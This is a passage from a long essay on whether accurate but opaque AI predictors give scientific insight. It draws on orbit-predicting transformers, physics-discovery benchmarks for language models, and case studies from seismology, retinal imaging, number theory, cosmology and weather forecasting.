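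Shalyt and colleagues acknowledge that the historical sketch is approximate. Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer, believed that his system rested on principles of cosmic harmony, and Kepler considered his work a "celestial physics" that explained the planets' motions. James Clerk Maxwell first reached his theory of electricity and magnetism by imagining whirling cells. Physicists later discarded the cells but kept the equations.

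The claim about AI also applies only to the most prominent systems. Researchers still use AI to search for equations, and Shalyt and colleagues themselves report that language models have found explicit formulas in particle physics. They also mention that in 2026 an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Mathematicians did not understand at first how the counterexample worked, but they soon explained and generalised it. So AI has not moved only towards opaque predictions, though its history does not support the idea that theories emerge on their own.

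Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a language model only on texts written before 1911, to see whether it could arrive at general relativity. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), reports that the independent researcher Michael Hla tried something similar, training a model on texts from before 1900. When Hla described the photoelectric effect to the model, one of its answers included the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but the model did not develop it, and most of its answers failed.

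One experiment with one model is weak evidence of what better systems could do. Clean tests are also difficult because later knowledge can slip into the training texts. Another team's model, which was meant to contain no information from after 1930, sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Hla's result does illustrate how much work remains after someone has the right finding and even the right idea. Einstein, for example, also derived an equation that experimenters could test.

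Some subjects may have no simple theory, however hard scientists look for one. Shalyt and colleagues connect the success of physics with the separation of scales, which means that small-scale details barely affect large-scale behaviour. An astronomer, for example, can calculate a planet's orbit without knowing anything about its atoms. Hydrogen was also an unusually favourable case because it has only one electron and one nucleus. In a protein, thousands of atoms affect one another, and changing a few of them can change the protein's shape. If no short description of folding exists, an accurate but opaque predictor may be the best anyone can get. Shalyt and colleagues leave open whether AlphaFold is such a case or whether biologists have missed the underlying law.

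## The argument that prediction without theory is not insight

Critics of opaque AI argue that a model's accuracy gives no reason to think it has found anything like a theory. Their argument runs:

1. Insight into a subject includes the ability to reason about cases unlike those already observed.
2. A model can predict familiar cases accurately without having this ability.
3. So accuracy on familiar cases is not evidence of insight.

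The opening premise is close to Woodward's view that an explanation answers what-if questions. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives a simple example of how a model can predict accurately without being able to answer such questions. An object moves around a fixed centre in a circle of radius 1. The pull towards the centre might weaken with the square of the distance, as gravity does, or grow in proportion to the distance, like the pull of a spring. If both pulls have strength 1 at radius 1, they produce the same motion, so nobody could tell from even an endless, perfectly precise recording which law is true. But if someone releases the object from rest at radius 2, it accelerates at 1/4 under the gravity-like law and at 2 under the spring-like one. A model trained on the circular motion could predict that motion perfectly and still be wrong about the release.

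The conclusion is slightly too strong. Suppose 10% of models contain the right theory, and 90% of these predict accurately, compared with 80% of the models without the theory. Learning that a model predicts accurately would then raise the probability that it contains the theory from 10% to about 11%. So accuracy is weak evidence when models without the theory predict almost as well. It is much stronger evidence when the test cases differ from the training cases, because fewer models without the theory will predict them accurately.

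### Ptolemy, Kepler and Newton

Defenders of the argument say that a theory applies to cases outside the data, is short enough for a person to hold in mind, and suggests new things to look for. The history of astronomy illustrates the first two advantages.

In the second century AD, Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets by combining circles. Each planet moved around a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moved around a larger circle with the Earth near its middle. This reproduced the way planets sometimes appear to move backwards among the stars. With enough circles, the method can approximate any closed path, even a square, so a good fit reveals little about what moves the planets.

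In the early 1600s, Kepler replaced the circles with one ellipse for each planet. He also found that the square of a planet's period, in years, equals the cube of its average distance from the sun, in units of the Earth's distance. For Mars the distance is 1.524, so its year should last √(1.524³), or 1.88 Earth years, which matches its observed year.

*Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) traces the steps from this rule to Newton's law of gravitation. An object that moves around a circle of radius *r* in time *T* accelerates towards the centre at 4π²*r*/*T*². If *T*² is proportional to *r*³, as Kepler found, the acceleration is proportional to 1/*r*². Newton proposed that any two objects attract each other in this way, with a force

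*F* = *Gm*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*²,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are their masses and *G* is a constant.

Newton could test his law of gravitation on a falling apple as well as on planets. The moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, so it should accelerate towards the Earth at 1/3,600 of the apple's rate. Dividing 9.8 metres per second squared by 3,600 gives 0.0027, which matches the value calculated from the moon's distance and period. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out that the same law covers cannonballs, tides and spacecraft. Nobody could have used a table of planetary positions, however accurate, to work out how apples fall.

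The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that the advantage of a short theory is that people can simulate it in their heads. For example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described a nerve impulse with four variables, and anyone who knows their theory can picture sodium rushing into the cell and potassium flowing out more slowly. The essay also claims that predictions barely improved when Newton's theory replaced Ptolemy's. That is wrong, because Kepler, who came between them, improved predictions enormously. His forecast of Mercury's passage across the sun in 1631 was off by about a sixth of a degree, compared with about five degrees for tables based on Copernicus's circles. The claim is closer to the truth for the step from Kepler to Newton, which at first widened the range of phenomena covered much more than it improved accuracy.

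### Radio

Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism is the usual example of a theory that suggested something new to look for. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Maxwell replaced a patchwork of separate laws with a few equations. These equations implied that electric and magnetic disturbances can travel through empty space as waves. From laboratory measurements of electric and magnetic forces, Maxwell calculated a speed of about 310,700 kilometres per second. This was close to a measured speed of light of about 314,900, and he concluded that light was such a wave. The equations also allowed waves at other frequencies. While testing the theory in the late 1880s, Heinrich Hertz produced waves of much lower frequency than light, and engineers later used such waves for radio.

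Djajadikerta argues that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted them perfectly but "would never have found radio". "Never" is too strong, because a predictor that covered every possible electromagnetic measurement would also predict that a spark can set off another in a wire loop some distance away. But someone would have had to ask about that arrangement, and without Maxwell's theory there was little reason to. Even seeing the effect might not have been enough. In 1879 the inventor David Hughes picked up signals from sparks several hundred metres away, but members of the Royal Society attributed them to a known effect, and he left the work unpublished for years.

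A model is also limited to the quantities people have recorded. The statistician William Farr found that deaths in London's 1849 cholera outbreak fell sharply with height above the Thames. He blamed bad air, which he thought collected in low places, but the low districts were also closer to the contaminated river. Djajadikerta notes that an AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted which districts would suffer most, but nobody could have learned about a microbe in the water from it.

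### An experiment with simulated planets

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler has also found Newton's law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets and a star between half and five times as massive as the sun. Each simulation produced a sequence of 1,000 positions at intervals of either one week or six months. The planets did not pull on one another, so each followed an exact ellipse.

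The network was a transformer, the type used in most language models, with 109 million weights. It predicted the next position in a sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. The researchers divided each direction in space into 7,000 intervals, which served as the network's vocabulary.

The network's predictions were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets had not moved.

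The researchers then fine-tuned the network, which means they trained it further on a new task, in this case to output the gravitational force on a planet. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's answers for the other points were poor. The task was feasible, because a program that simply copied the forces from the most similar cases did well with the same amount of data when given the true masses, positions and velocities.

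In a larger test, the network learned to output the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. The researchers used symbolic regression, an automated search for short equations, to find a formula relating its answers to the masses and the distance. They did this for five samples, which they called galaxies:

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| True law | *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*² |
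| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45)/(1/*r* + *m*<sub>2</sub>) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*<sub>1</sub>)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*<sub>1</sub>) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e<sup>*m*<sub>2</sub></sup>)) |

Three of these formulas leave out distance. The cosine of a cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1, so the force hardly varies for galaxies 2 and 5. In the simulations, planets orbited at between 0.3 and 42 times the Earth's distance from the sun, a range over which true gravity varies by a factor of almost 20,000. When the researchers applied the same search to the simple program's answers, they recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

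Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This is doubtful because all five samples were drawn at random from the answers of one fine-tuned network. More likely, no short formula describes the network well, and the search returned a different bad fit each time. The result still counts against the idea that the network had found Newton's law, since the search would probably have recovered the law if the network's answers had followed it.

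One could also object that the test was unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so the network could not infer the mass from the positions. The researchers partly made up for this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. They recovered the formula *m*<sub>1</sub>/e<sup>*r*</sup>, in which the force at least weakens with distance, but which is still wrong.

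### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test. Any system that learns from a few examples has to guess about other cases, and its inductive bias is its tendency to favor some guesses over others. Someone who thinks in Newtonian terms would expect two planets with the same masses, positions and velocities to behave alike, whatever their past.

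To check whether a network guesses like this, the researchers invent a rule that depends only on the true state of the system. They fine-tune the network on 100 examples of the rule and record its guesses for new cases. After repeating this with 100 different rules, they check whether the network tends to give similar answers for similar states and different answers for different ones. The orbit network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states.

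The researchers also tested networks on a token moving along a short line and on the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing tiles. The Othello networks received only lists of moves, and the true state was the resulting board. The next move the transformer rated most likely was legal 99.9% of the time. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had lowered the second score. Further tests suggested that the networks tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves, and telling such boards apart helps little in predicting a legal next move.

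However, the training on games helped with other tasks. When the researchers taught both transformers to judge which player had more tiles on the board, the one that had learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, and the other 75%. A network that scores low on the probe may therefore still have learned something useful about the board.

### Did the network learn Kepler's laws?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure on assumptions built into the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided positions into intervals and represented each interval as a separate word. The network therefore began by treating neighbouring intervals as no more related than any two words, and it never fully learned which ones were close together. Liu and colleagues supplied the positions as ordinary numbers instead. Small errors then built up until the predicted planets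 fell into the sun or flew away, so they added random noise to the training data, which taught the network to recover from errors.

The redesigned network predicted orbits well. When it used the last 100 positions, the researchers could read the size and shape of the ellipse from its internal numbers almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), but the force less accurately (R² of about 0.9). When it used only the last two positions, the result reversed, with an R² of 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. They call the first version Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

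Any network that accurately predicts a planet's next position from its current and previous positions has to compute something very close to the acceleration due to gravity. If the planet moved in a straight line at constant speed, its next position would be twice the current position minus the previous one. Gravity changes this by roughly the acceleration times the square of the time step. For a planet on a circle of radius 1 with an acceleration of 1 and a time step of 0.2, this approximation gives a change of 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, and the actual change is 0.0399.

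The Newtonian result is less impressive than it sounds. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's theory. The star's pull was also the same in every simulation, so the network did not have to learn how the force depends on mass.

They found that the Keplerian version predicted better because it was less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the two by accuracy alone would have rejected the one that computes forces.

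Ziming Liu draws a more favourable conclusion in the essay *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* People can predict the path of a ball without knowing Newton's equations, and several different models can fit the same facts. In Liu's view, a network that has learned Kepler's laws has learned something true about planets, even if it has not learned Newton's deeper law. This is reasonable, since Kepler's laws are short and hold for planets that nobody has observed. But Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in their own redesigned network, so it is unclear whether the original network had learned them too. Liu also expects that more varied tasks would lead networks towards Newton's laws, which still apply to chaotic motion, where fitting ellipses fails.

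Another approach is to teach a network some physics directly. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained a transformer of about the same size to predict a planet's angular momentum as well as its next position. Angular momentum measures a body's motion around a centre and stays constant for a planet orbiting a star. Over five training runs, the average squared error in position fell from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units (an astronomical unit is the Earth's distance from the sun). Training on a quantity that changes along the orbit gave an average error of 2.0, so the benefit seems to depend on choosing the right quantity.

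Forces remained difficult to recover after fine-tuning. Christou and colleagues measured how well a network's forces lined up with the true ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random directions would give. A plain network scored 0.34, and the best of nine designs scored 0.54. More accurate forecasts also did not always follow physical laws more closely. The design with the most accurate positions let angular momentum drift further than a less accurate one did.

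### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it may destroy the knowledge that researchers are trying to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this happened in the orbit experiment. They repeated the experiment without changing the trained network, and fitted a linear formula to convert its internal numbers into forces. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the results had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with only 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear formula applied directly to the positions reached 0.45, so much of the accuracy came from the network.

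Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made speed and distance harder to read from the network. They attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. When they applied symbolic regression to the forces from the unchanged network, the formula contained a 1/*r*² term plus a messier remainder.

This is strong evidence that the original network contained more physics than Vafa and colleagues found. But a network can contain information without using it, and any accurate forecast of positions implicitly contains the accelerations. To fit their linear formula, the researchers also had to know the true forces, which an astronomer before Newton could not have supplied. The network may have contained part of the theory, but its accuracy alone would not have given such an astronomer any insight into gravity.

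### What this implies for general models

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects that the orbit network is tiny, with 109 million weights compared with one to two trillion in the largest language models. The network was also trained only on positions, whereas language models are trained on text that includes physics textbooks.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the true strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. The models mostly estimated the other values badly, and symbolic regression again produced wrong laws. Their training data had described Newton's law many times, so the models apparently failed to recognise where it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems, and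 much stronger models have appeared since.

Newer tests use worlds with altered physics, so that models cannot just recall a known law. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) let 11 models run experiments in 22 simulated worlds, some of which contained hidden particles or forces that changed over time. To pass, a model had to predict the motion of new particles accurately and explain the physics well enough to meet an expert's marking scheme. The strongest models passed in about half the worlds. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, so better prediction does not always mean better explanation in large models either.

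*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which 12 models explored simulated rooms with no assigned task. The models could push and throw objects and build tools, but the researchers did not tell them that most rooms had an altered physical law. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified the law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its attempts, and in 28.6% when the researchers told it to look for altered laws and gave it a clue. None of the other 11 models ever did both. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of its attempts, but never with adequate evidence.

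In one of the rooms, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided. They could have swapped colours, or each could have flipped to the other colour. GPT-6 Astra tested this by making two red balls collide, since a swap would leave both red and a flip would turn both blue. They stayed red. The model had worked out what each hypothesis implied for a case it had not seen, which is the ability that proponents of the argument call insight.

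The orbit experiment shows that an AI system can predict accurately without gaining insight, but it does not show that AI systems cannot gain it. General models can state theories, work out their consequences and test them, though they often failed in these worlds.

### Chomsky, Norvig and subjects without a short theory

Gravity follows a short law that a neural network can fail to find, but protein folding may have no such law. In 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Peter Norvig disagreed over whether a short theory can explain language.

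At a symposium at MIT, Chomsky argued that statistical models might imitate language well without explaining how people produce it. He compared them to a physics that ignores balls rolling down frictionless planes and analyses huge numbers of videotapes of what happens outside his window. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes his remark that this would predict what happens next "way better than anybody in the physics department could do", but he did not consider that a success in science.

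Norvig replied in an essay that many phenomena, including language, involve chance and are most simply described by a probabilistic model. He also discussed an argument Chomsky had made in 1957. Chomsky had pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse are not, although probably neither had ever occurred in English, and concluded that statistics could not explain the difference. The computer scientist Fernando Pereira later trained a statistical model on newspaper text that rated the grammatical version about 200,000 times as probable. A model without a short theory had correctly handled a sentence it had never seen, and language models have since become far better at this.

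The part of the argument that depends on compression is weaker if some subjects have no short account. English, for example, may need both short rules and long lists. Most verbs form the past tense by adding *-ed*, and children apply this rule to verbs they have never heard, but speakers have to learn roughly 200 exceptions, such as *went* and *sang*, one by one. If the best possible account of a subject is too long for anyone to hold in mind, a model's length is not a sign that it has missed something.

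Even a complicated model should handle new kinds of cases, so the demand for reach still holds. A complicated predictor also doesn't show that no short theory exists. The orbit network had 109 million weights, yet the orbits it predicted follow from a law with one constant. The leaves outside Chomsky's window follow short laws of motion too, even though a physicist could not calculate where each one will land.

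## Opaque predictions that raised scientific questions

Duede defends opaque models by arguing that a network's success can suggest where to look, and that scientists can then find and test an explanation by other means. Five cases, from seismology, medicine, mathematics, cosmology and meteorology, show roughly how well this works in practice. Each began when a computer model did something that experts could not do or did not expect. In a sixth case, physicists used a network to look for surprises and found none.

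### Aftershocks

Thousands of smaller earthquakes, called aftershocks, can follow a large one. Seismologists have had an empirical formula for how quickly they die away since 1894, but forecasting where they will happen is harder. The best-known physical method calculates the change in Coulomb stress,

ΔCFS = Δτ − μΔσ,

where Δτ is the change in the stress pushing a fault to slip, Δσ is the change in the pressure clamping its two sides together, and μ measures friction. A large earthquake raises this quantity in some places and lowers it in others. Aftershocks should therefore cluster in some zones and avoid others, which seismologists call stress shadows.

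DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, tried a neural network instead. They divided the ground around 118 large earthquakes into cells five kilometres wide and calculated how each earthquake had changed the stress in every cell. The network used these stress changes, without their signs, to predict which cells would contain an aftershock within a year.

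They measured its accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cell with aftershocks gets a higher score than a randomly chosen cell without any. Guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.849 on earthquakes outside its training data, compared with 0.583 for the Coulomb criterion. Both methods had low precision because few cells contain aftershocks. Of the cells that the network marked as likely to have aftershocks, 6% had any, compared with 3% for the Coulomb criterion.

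The network had 13,451 weights, so nobody could tell from them what it had learned. Its success raised the question of which property of the stress matters, if Coulomb stress does not. To find out, DeVries and her colleagues gave the network an idealised earthquake and compared its forecast with 40 simple measures. Three of the measures each accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the forecast. These were the largest change in shear stress, a criterion that engineers use to predict when metal will give way, and the sum of the sizes of the six stress components. The forecast also had no stress shadows beside the fault, and showed a higher risk within about ten kilometres of the fault in every direction.

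A year later, Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, showed that the network was unnecessary. They took one of the three stress measures, put it into a formula with two adjustable numbers, and got an AUC of 0.85. They then dropped stress altogether and used only quantities that seismologists can estimate soon after an earthquake, the distance *r* from the fault that slipped and the average slip *d*, both in metres:

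score = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(10.18 − 2.32 log *r* + 1.16 log *d*)</sup>),

with logarithms to base 10. For an earthquake with one metre of slip, a cell 10 kilometres away scores 0.71 and a cell 100 kilometres away scores 0.19. This formula reached an AUC of 0.86, slightly better than the network.

In *Forecasting aftershocks*, Mignan (2019) explains why a large network added so little. Deep networks do well on images, where the pattern is spread over hundreds of pixels or more. This network received 12 numbers about one cell at a time rather than a map, and those numbers mostly reflected how close the cell was to the fault. Seismologists already knew that aftershocks become rarer with distance from the fault.

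The case matters to philosophers because Duede used it as an example of an opaque model guiding research. Champion, in *Strong Novelty Regained*, agrees with him and argues that the network narrowed researchers' uncertainty. In Champion's account, the Coulomb criterion did little better than chance and nobody knew whether any other property would help, so a much better prediction gave researchers a reason to look for one. The argument is weak because the research group already knew of better properties before it trained the network. As Mignan and Broccardo point out, the same group had published a ranking of simple stress measures in 2017, and several of them had an AUC of about 0.85.

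We now know why the network predicted well, but this does not settle what triggers aftershocks. Stress changes shrink with distance from the fault, so a formula based on distance and one based on stress make similar forecasts. Mignan suggests, in what he describes as speculation, that even Coulomb stress might fit the pattern if the calculation assumed that the large earthquake had released all the stress in the region.

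More recently, in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*, Zhu (2026) trained a network on maps of past earthquakes, including those in the first 1.6 hours after a large one. He tested it on 80 earthquakes from 2024 and 2025 against the model that the US Geological Survey uses for public forecasts. By one measure, the network's predicted aftershocks for the first three hours would have to be moved an average of 1.9 map squares to match the real ones, compared with 6.6 for the official model. After the 2024 earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula, the aftershocks stretched about 150 kilometres along the fault. The network's forecast had this shape, whereas the official one was a broad circle. In southern California, the network did only about as well as the standard statistical model, which can use dense records there.

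Zhu's network also reproduced the gradual decline in aftershocks, a long-known pattern that nobody had built into it. He suggests changing the network's inputs and watching how its forecasts respond, which might reveal the early aftershocks that matter most. Until someone does this, the improved forecasts do not improve the theory of aftershocks.

### A person's sex from a photograph of the eye

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. The photographs show blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the fovea (the small pit responsible for sharp vision). In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained neural networks on such photographs from 284,335 patients. They wanted to estimate the risk of heart disease,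 so they had the networks predict risk factors such as age, blood pressure and sex.

The networks' age estimates were off by about 3.3 years on average, compared with about seven years for guessing the average age every time. They predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, which means that if they were shown retinal photographs of one man and one woman, they would give the man's the higher "male" score 97% of the time. Ophthalmologists had not known that the photographs contained this information, let alone where. The result held for a mostly white group in Britain and a mostly Hispanic group in the United States, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk of one set of photographs.

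*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports similar results from a separately trained network, which had an AUC of 0.93. On photographs from a London eye hospital, the network was right for 85% of the eyes with a healthy fovea and 69% of those with a diseased one. This suggests that some of the information is near the fovea. But the network was right for 77% of photographs that specialists had rejected because they could not see the retina clearly enough.

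Researchers first tried to locate the signal with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In Poplin and colleagues' study, the maps for predictions of sex mainly highlighted the optic disc. Such a map doesn't show which feature of the highlighted area the network is using. The disc might be larger in men, or brighter, or have a sharper edge.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, turned these hints into hypotheses they could test without the network. They trained their own network on 4,746 photographs and made heat maps. They also had a program alter photographs until the network rated them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a more prominent optic disc. From these results, they wrote 14 hypotheses, such as that men's retinal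 vessels have more branches.

They then measured these features in 100 photographs not used in training, and nine of the 14 differed between men and women as expected. When they measured those nine in another 400 photographs, five of the differences appeared again. In men, the vessels were longer in total and had more branches and branching points. They also covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

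Testing each hypothesis twice guarded against false positives. If none of the 14 hypotheses were true and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, the expected number passing both tests would be 14 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.035. So these differences are very probably real. But the five are related rather than independent discoveries, because a network of vessels with more branches will usually have more branching points and a greater total length.

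The researchers also tested whether people could learn to see the differences. When shown pairs of photographs, 26 ophthalmologists picked out the man's eye 52% of the time, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of training on the new features, they did significantly better. This comes close to what de Regt means by understanding a theory, because the doctors could now recognise at a glance something they had previously missed.

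However, Delavari and colleagues took their hints from a much weaker network than Poplin and colleagues', so these features may be only a small part of what the stronger network used. The weaker network had an AUC of 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another, probably because it had far fewer examples to learn from. The measurements also do not explain why men's and women's retinas differ.

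In a follow-up, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), the group studied patients with retinal damage from diabetes. They matched men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. The heat maps highlighted the area around the fovea in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that women may be more prone to swelling near the fovea and men to the growth of abnormal new vessels. They have not tested this, and say they do not know which features the network relied on. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features used to predict sex as elusive.

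### Murmurations of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − *x*. Number theorists want to know which solutions are whole numbers or fractions. Some curves have finitely many such solutions, while others have infinitely many that can all be generated from a few starting solutions. The rank of a curve is roughly the number of starting solutions needed to generate the infinite families, so a curve with finitely many solutions has rank 0.

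Ranks are hard to calculate, but solutions are easy to count "modulo" a prime *p*, which means keeping only the remainders after dividing by *p*. With *p* = 5, the equation above has seven solutions. Mathematicians write *a*<sub>p</sub> for *p* minus this count, so here *a*<sub>5</sub> = 5 − 7 = −2.

In 2020, Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver trained standard machine-learning programs to predict a curve's rank from a list of its *a*<sub>p</sub> values. The programs were right more than 97% of the time. This was less mysterious than the retina result, because mathematicians had expected since the 1960s that curves of higher rank would have more solutions modulo primes, and so lower values of *a*<sub>p</sub>. But that expectation did not explain what pattern in the list made the programs so accurate.

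Alexey Pozdnyakov, then an undergraduate, joined the project and plotted the average value of *a*<sub>p</sub> for each prime *p*. Each average covered all the known curves of a given rank whose conductor, a whole number that measures a curve's complexity, lay in a certain range. The averages rose and fell in smooth waves, where one might have expected a featureless scatter, and the waves for rank 0 and rank 1 were close to mirror images. *Murmurations of elliptic curves* (2022), by He, Lee, Oliver and Pozdnyakov, reported the pattern and took its name from the shifting shapes that flocks of starlings make.

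The waves depended mainly on the ratio of the prime to the conductor. If a peak appears near *p* = 2,000 for conductors around 10,000, it should appear near *p* = 20,000 for conductors around 100,000. This gave mathematicians a specific pattern to explain, much as Balmer's formula did for Bohr.

Nina Zubrilina partly explained the pattern in *Murmurations* (2023). She worked with modular forms, highly symmetric functions that, like elliptic curves, come with lists of numbers *a*<sub>p</sub>. Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, but most modular forms do not come from elliptic curves. Zubrilina used a trace formula, which turns a sum over many modular forms into one that mathematicians can estimate, and derived an exact expression for the waves. Her theorem shows that the pattern is not an accident of the available tables, but it does not prove that the original pattern continues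 forever, because elliptic curves make up only a small fraction of the forms in her average.

Other mathematicians have since found murmurations in several related families. Some of their proofs, including part of Lee, Oliver and Pozdnyakov's *Murmurations of Dirichlet characters* (2023), assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about functions that encode information about primes. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to prove the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, the functions attached to Dirichlet characters. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and an outside mathematician, Michael Rubinstein, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Murmuration results that assumed only this version now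 hold without the assumption, but those that also need the hypothesis for modular forms remain conditional. Zubrilina's theorem did not need the hypothesis.

For elliptic curves themselves, Will Sawin and Andrew Sutherland proposed an explicit formula in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025). Height measures the size of the numbers in a curve's equation. The formula agrees well with the data, and they proved a theorem about a closely related average, but the formula is still a conjecture.

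Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of a prediction leading to new theory. The programs were only partly responsible. Their accuracy gave a few people a reason to average the tables of curves, but the tables had existed for years and anyone could have averaged them.

### The universe in one galaxy

Matter makes up about 30% of the universe's total energy, a share cosmologists call Ω<sub>m</sub>. They usually estimate it from surveys of many galaxies or from radiation left over from the early universe. In *Cosmology with one galaxy?* (2022), Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues reported that a neural network could infer it from a single simulated galaxy.

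The study used 2,000 simulated universes in which Ω<sub>m</sub> ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. The network received the properties of one galaxy, such as the mass of its stars, their chemical composition and how fast matter orbits within it. It estimated Ω<sub>m</sub> to within about 10%, so if the true value was 0.30, it would typically be off by about 0.03. This worked for both large and small galaxies.

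The result was surprising because galaxies vary so much. Exploding stars and black holes blow gas out of them, which would be expected to hide any trace of how much matter the whole universe contains. The researchers tested which properties mattered most and proposed an explanation based on dark matter. All the simulated universes had the same amount of ordinary matter, about 0.049 on the same scale, so it made up 49% of all matter when Ω<sub>m</sub> was 0.1 but only about 10% when Ω<sub>m</sub> was 0.5. The rest was dark matter, which does not form stars but adds to a galaxy's gravity. With more dark matter, matter in a galaxy should orbit faster for a given mass of stars.

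That explanation is plausible, but the network failed an important test. When trained on galaxies from one simulation code, it gave unreliable answers for galaxies from another. The study used two codes, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, which have different simplified rules for how stars and black holes affect the gas around them. Programmers use such rules because no simulation can follow every star.

Nicolas Echeverri-Rojas and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and tested networks on galaxies from four codes. The networks did well on a large share of the unfamiliar galaxies and failed badly on a small share. Removing the galaxies that looked least like those in the training data improved the results considerably. In 2024, another group tried combining several galaxies, which made the estimates more precise but did not solve the problem.

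This is an example of what Sullivan calls link uncertainty. A real galaxy does not follow the rules of any of these codes. If a network can be wrong about galaxies from another simulation, astronomers have no good reason to trust its predictions about the Milky Way. The relation between galaxies and Ω<sub>m</sub> might be real but partly hidden by each code's peculiarities, or each network might depend heavily on those peculiarities.

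Amanda Lue and colleagues (2025) investigated how the relation arises in the simulations. They trained a network to compress the properties of galaxies from universes with standard settings into a few numbers, then reconstruct the properties from those numbers. The reconstructions were much worse for galaxies from a universe with a different Ω<sub>m</sub>, but changing the clumpiness of matter made almost no difference. So changing Ω<sub>m</sub> seems to produce galaxies with combinations of properties not found in the standard universe, while changing the clumpiness doesn't. This helps to explain why the original network could infer Ω<sub>m</sub> but not the clumpiness. It doesn't show whether real galaxies behave the same way.

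### Weather beyond two weeks

Meteorologists generally believe that nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. The reason goes back to a 1969 paper by Edward Lorenz. Errors in the smallest features of the weather spread to larger ones, and they spread faster when the features are smaller. In a simple version of his argument, each time the size of the features is halved, the time errors take to spread falls to about 63% of what it was.

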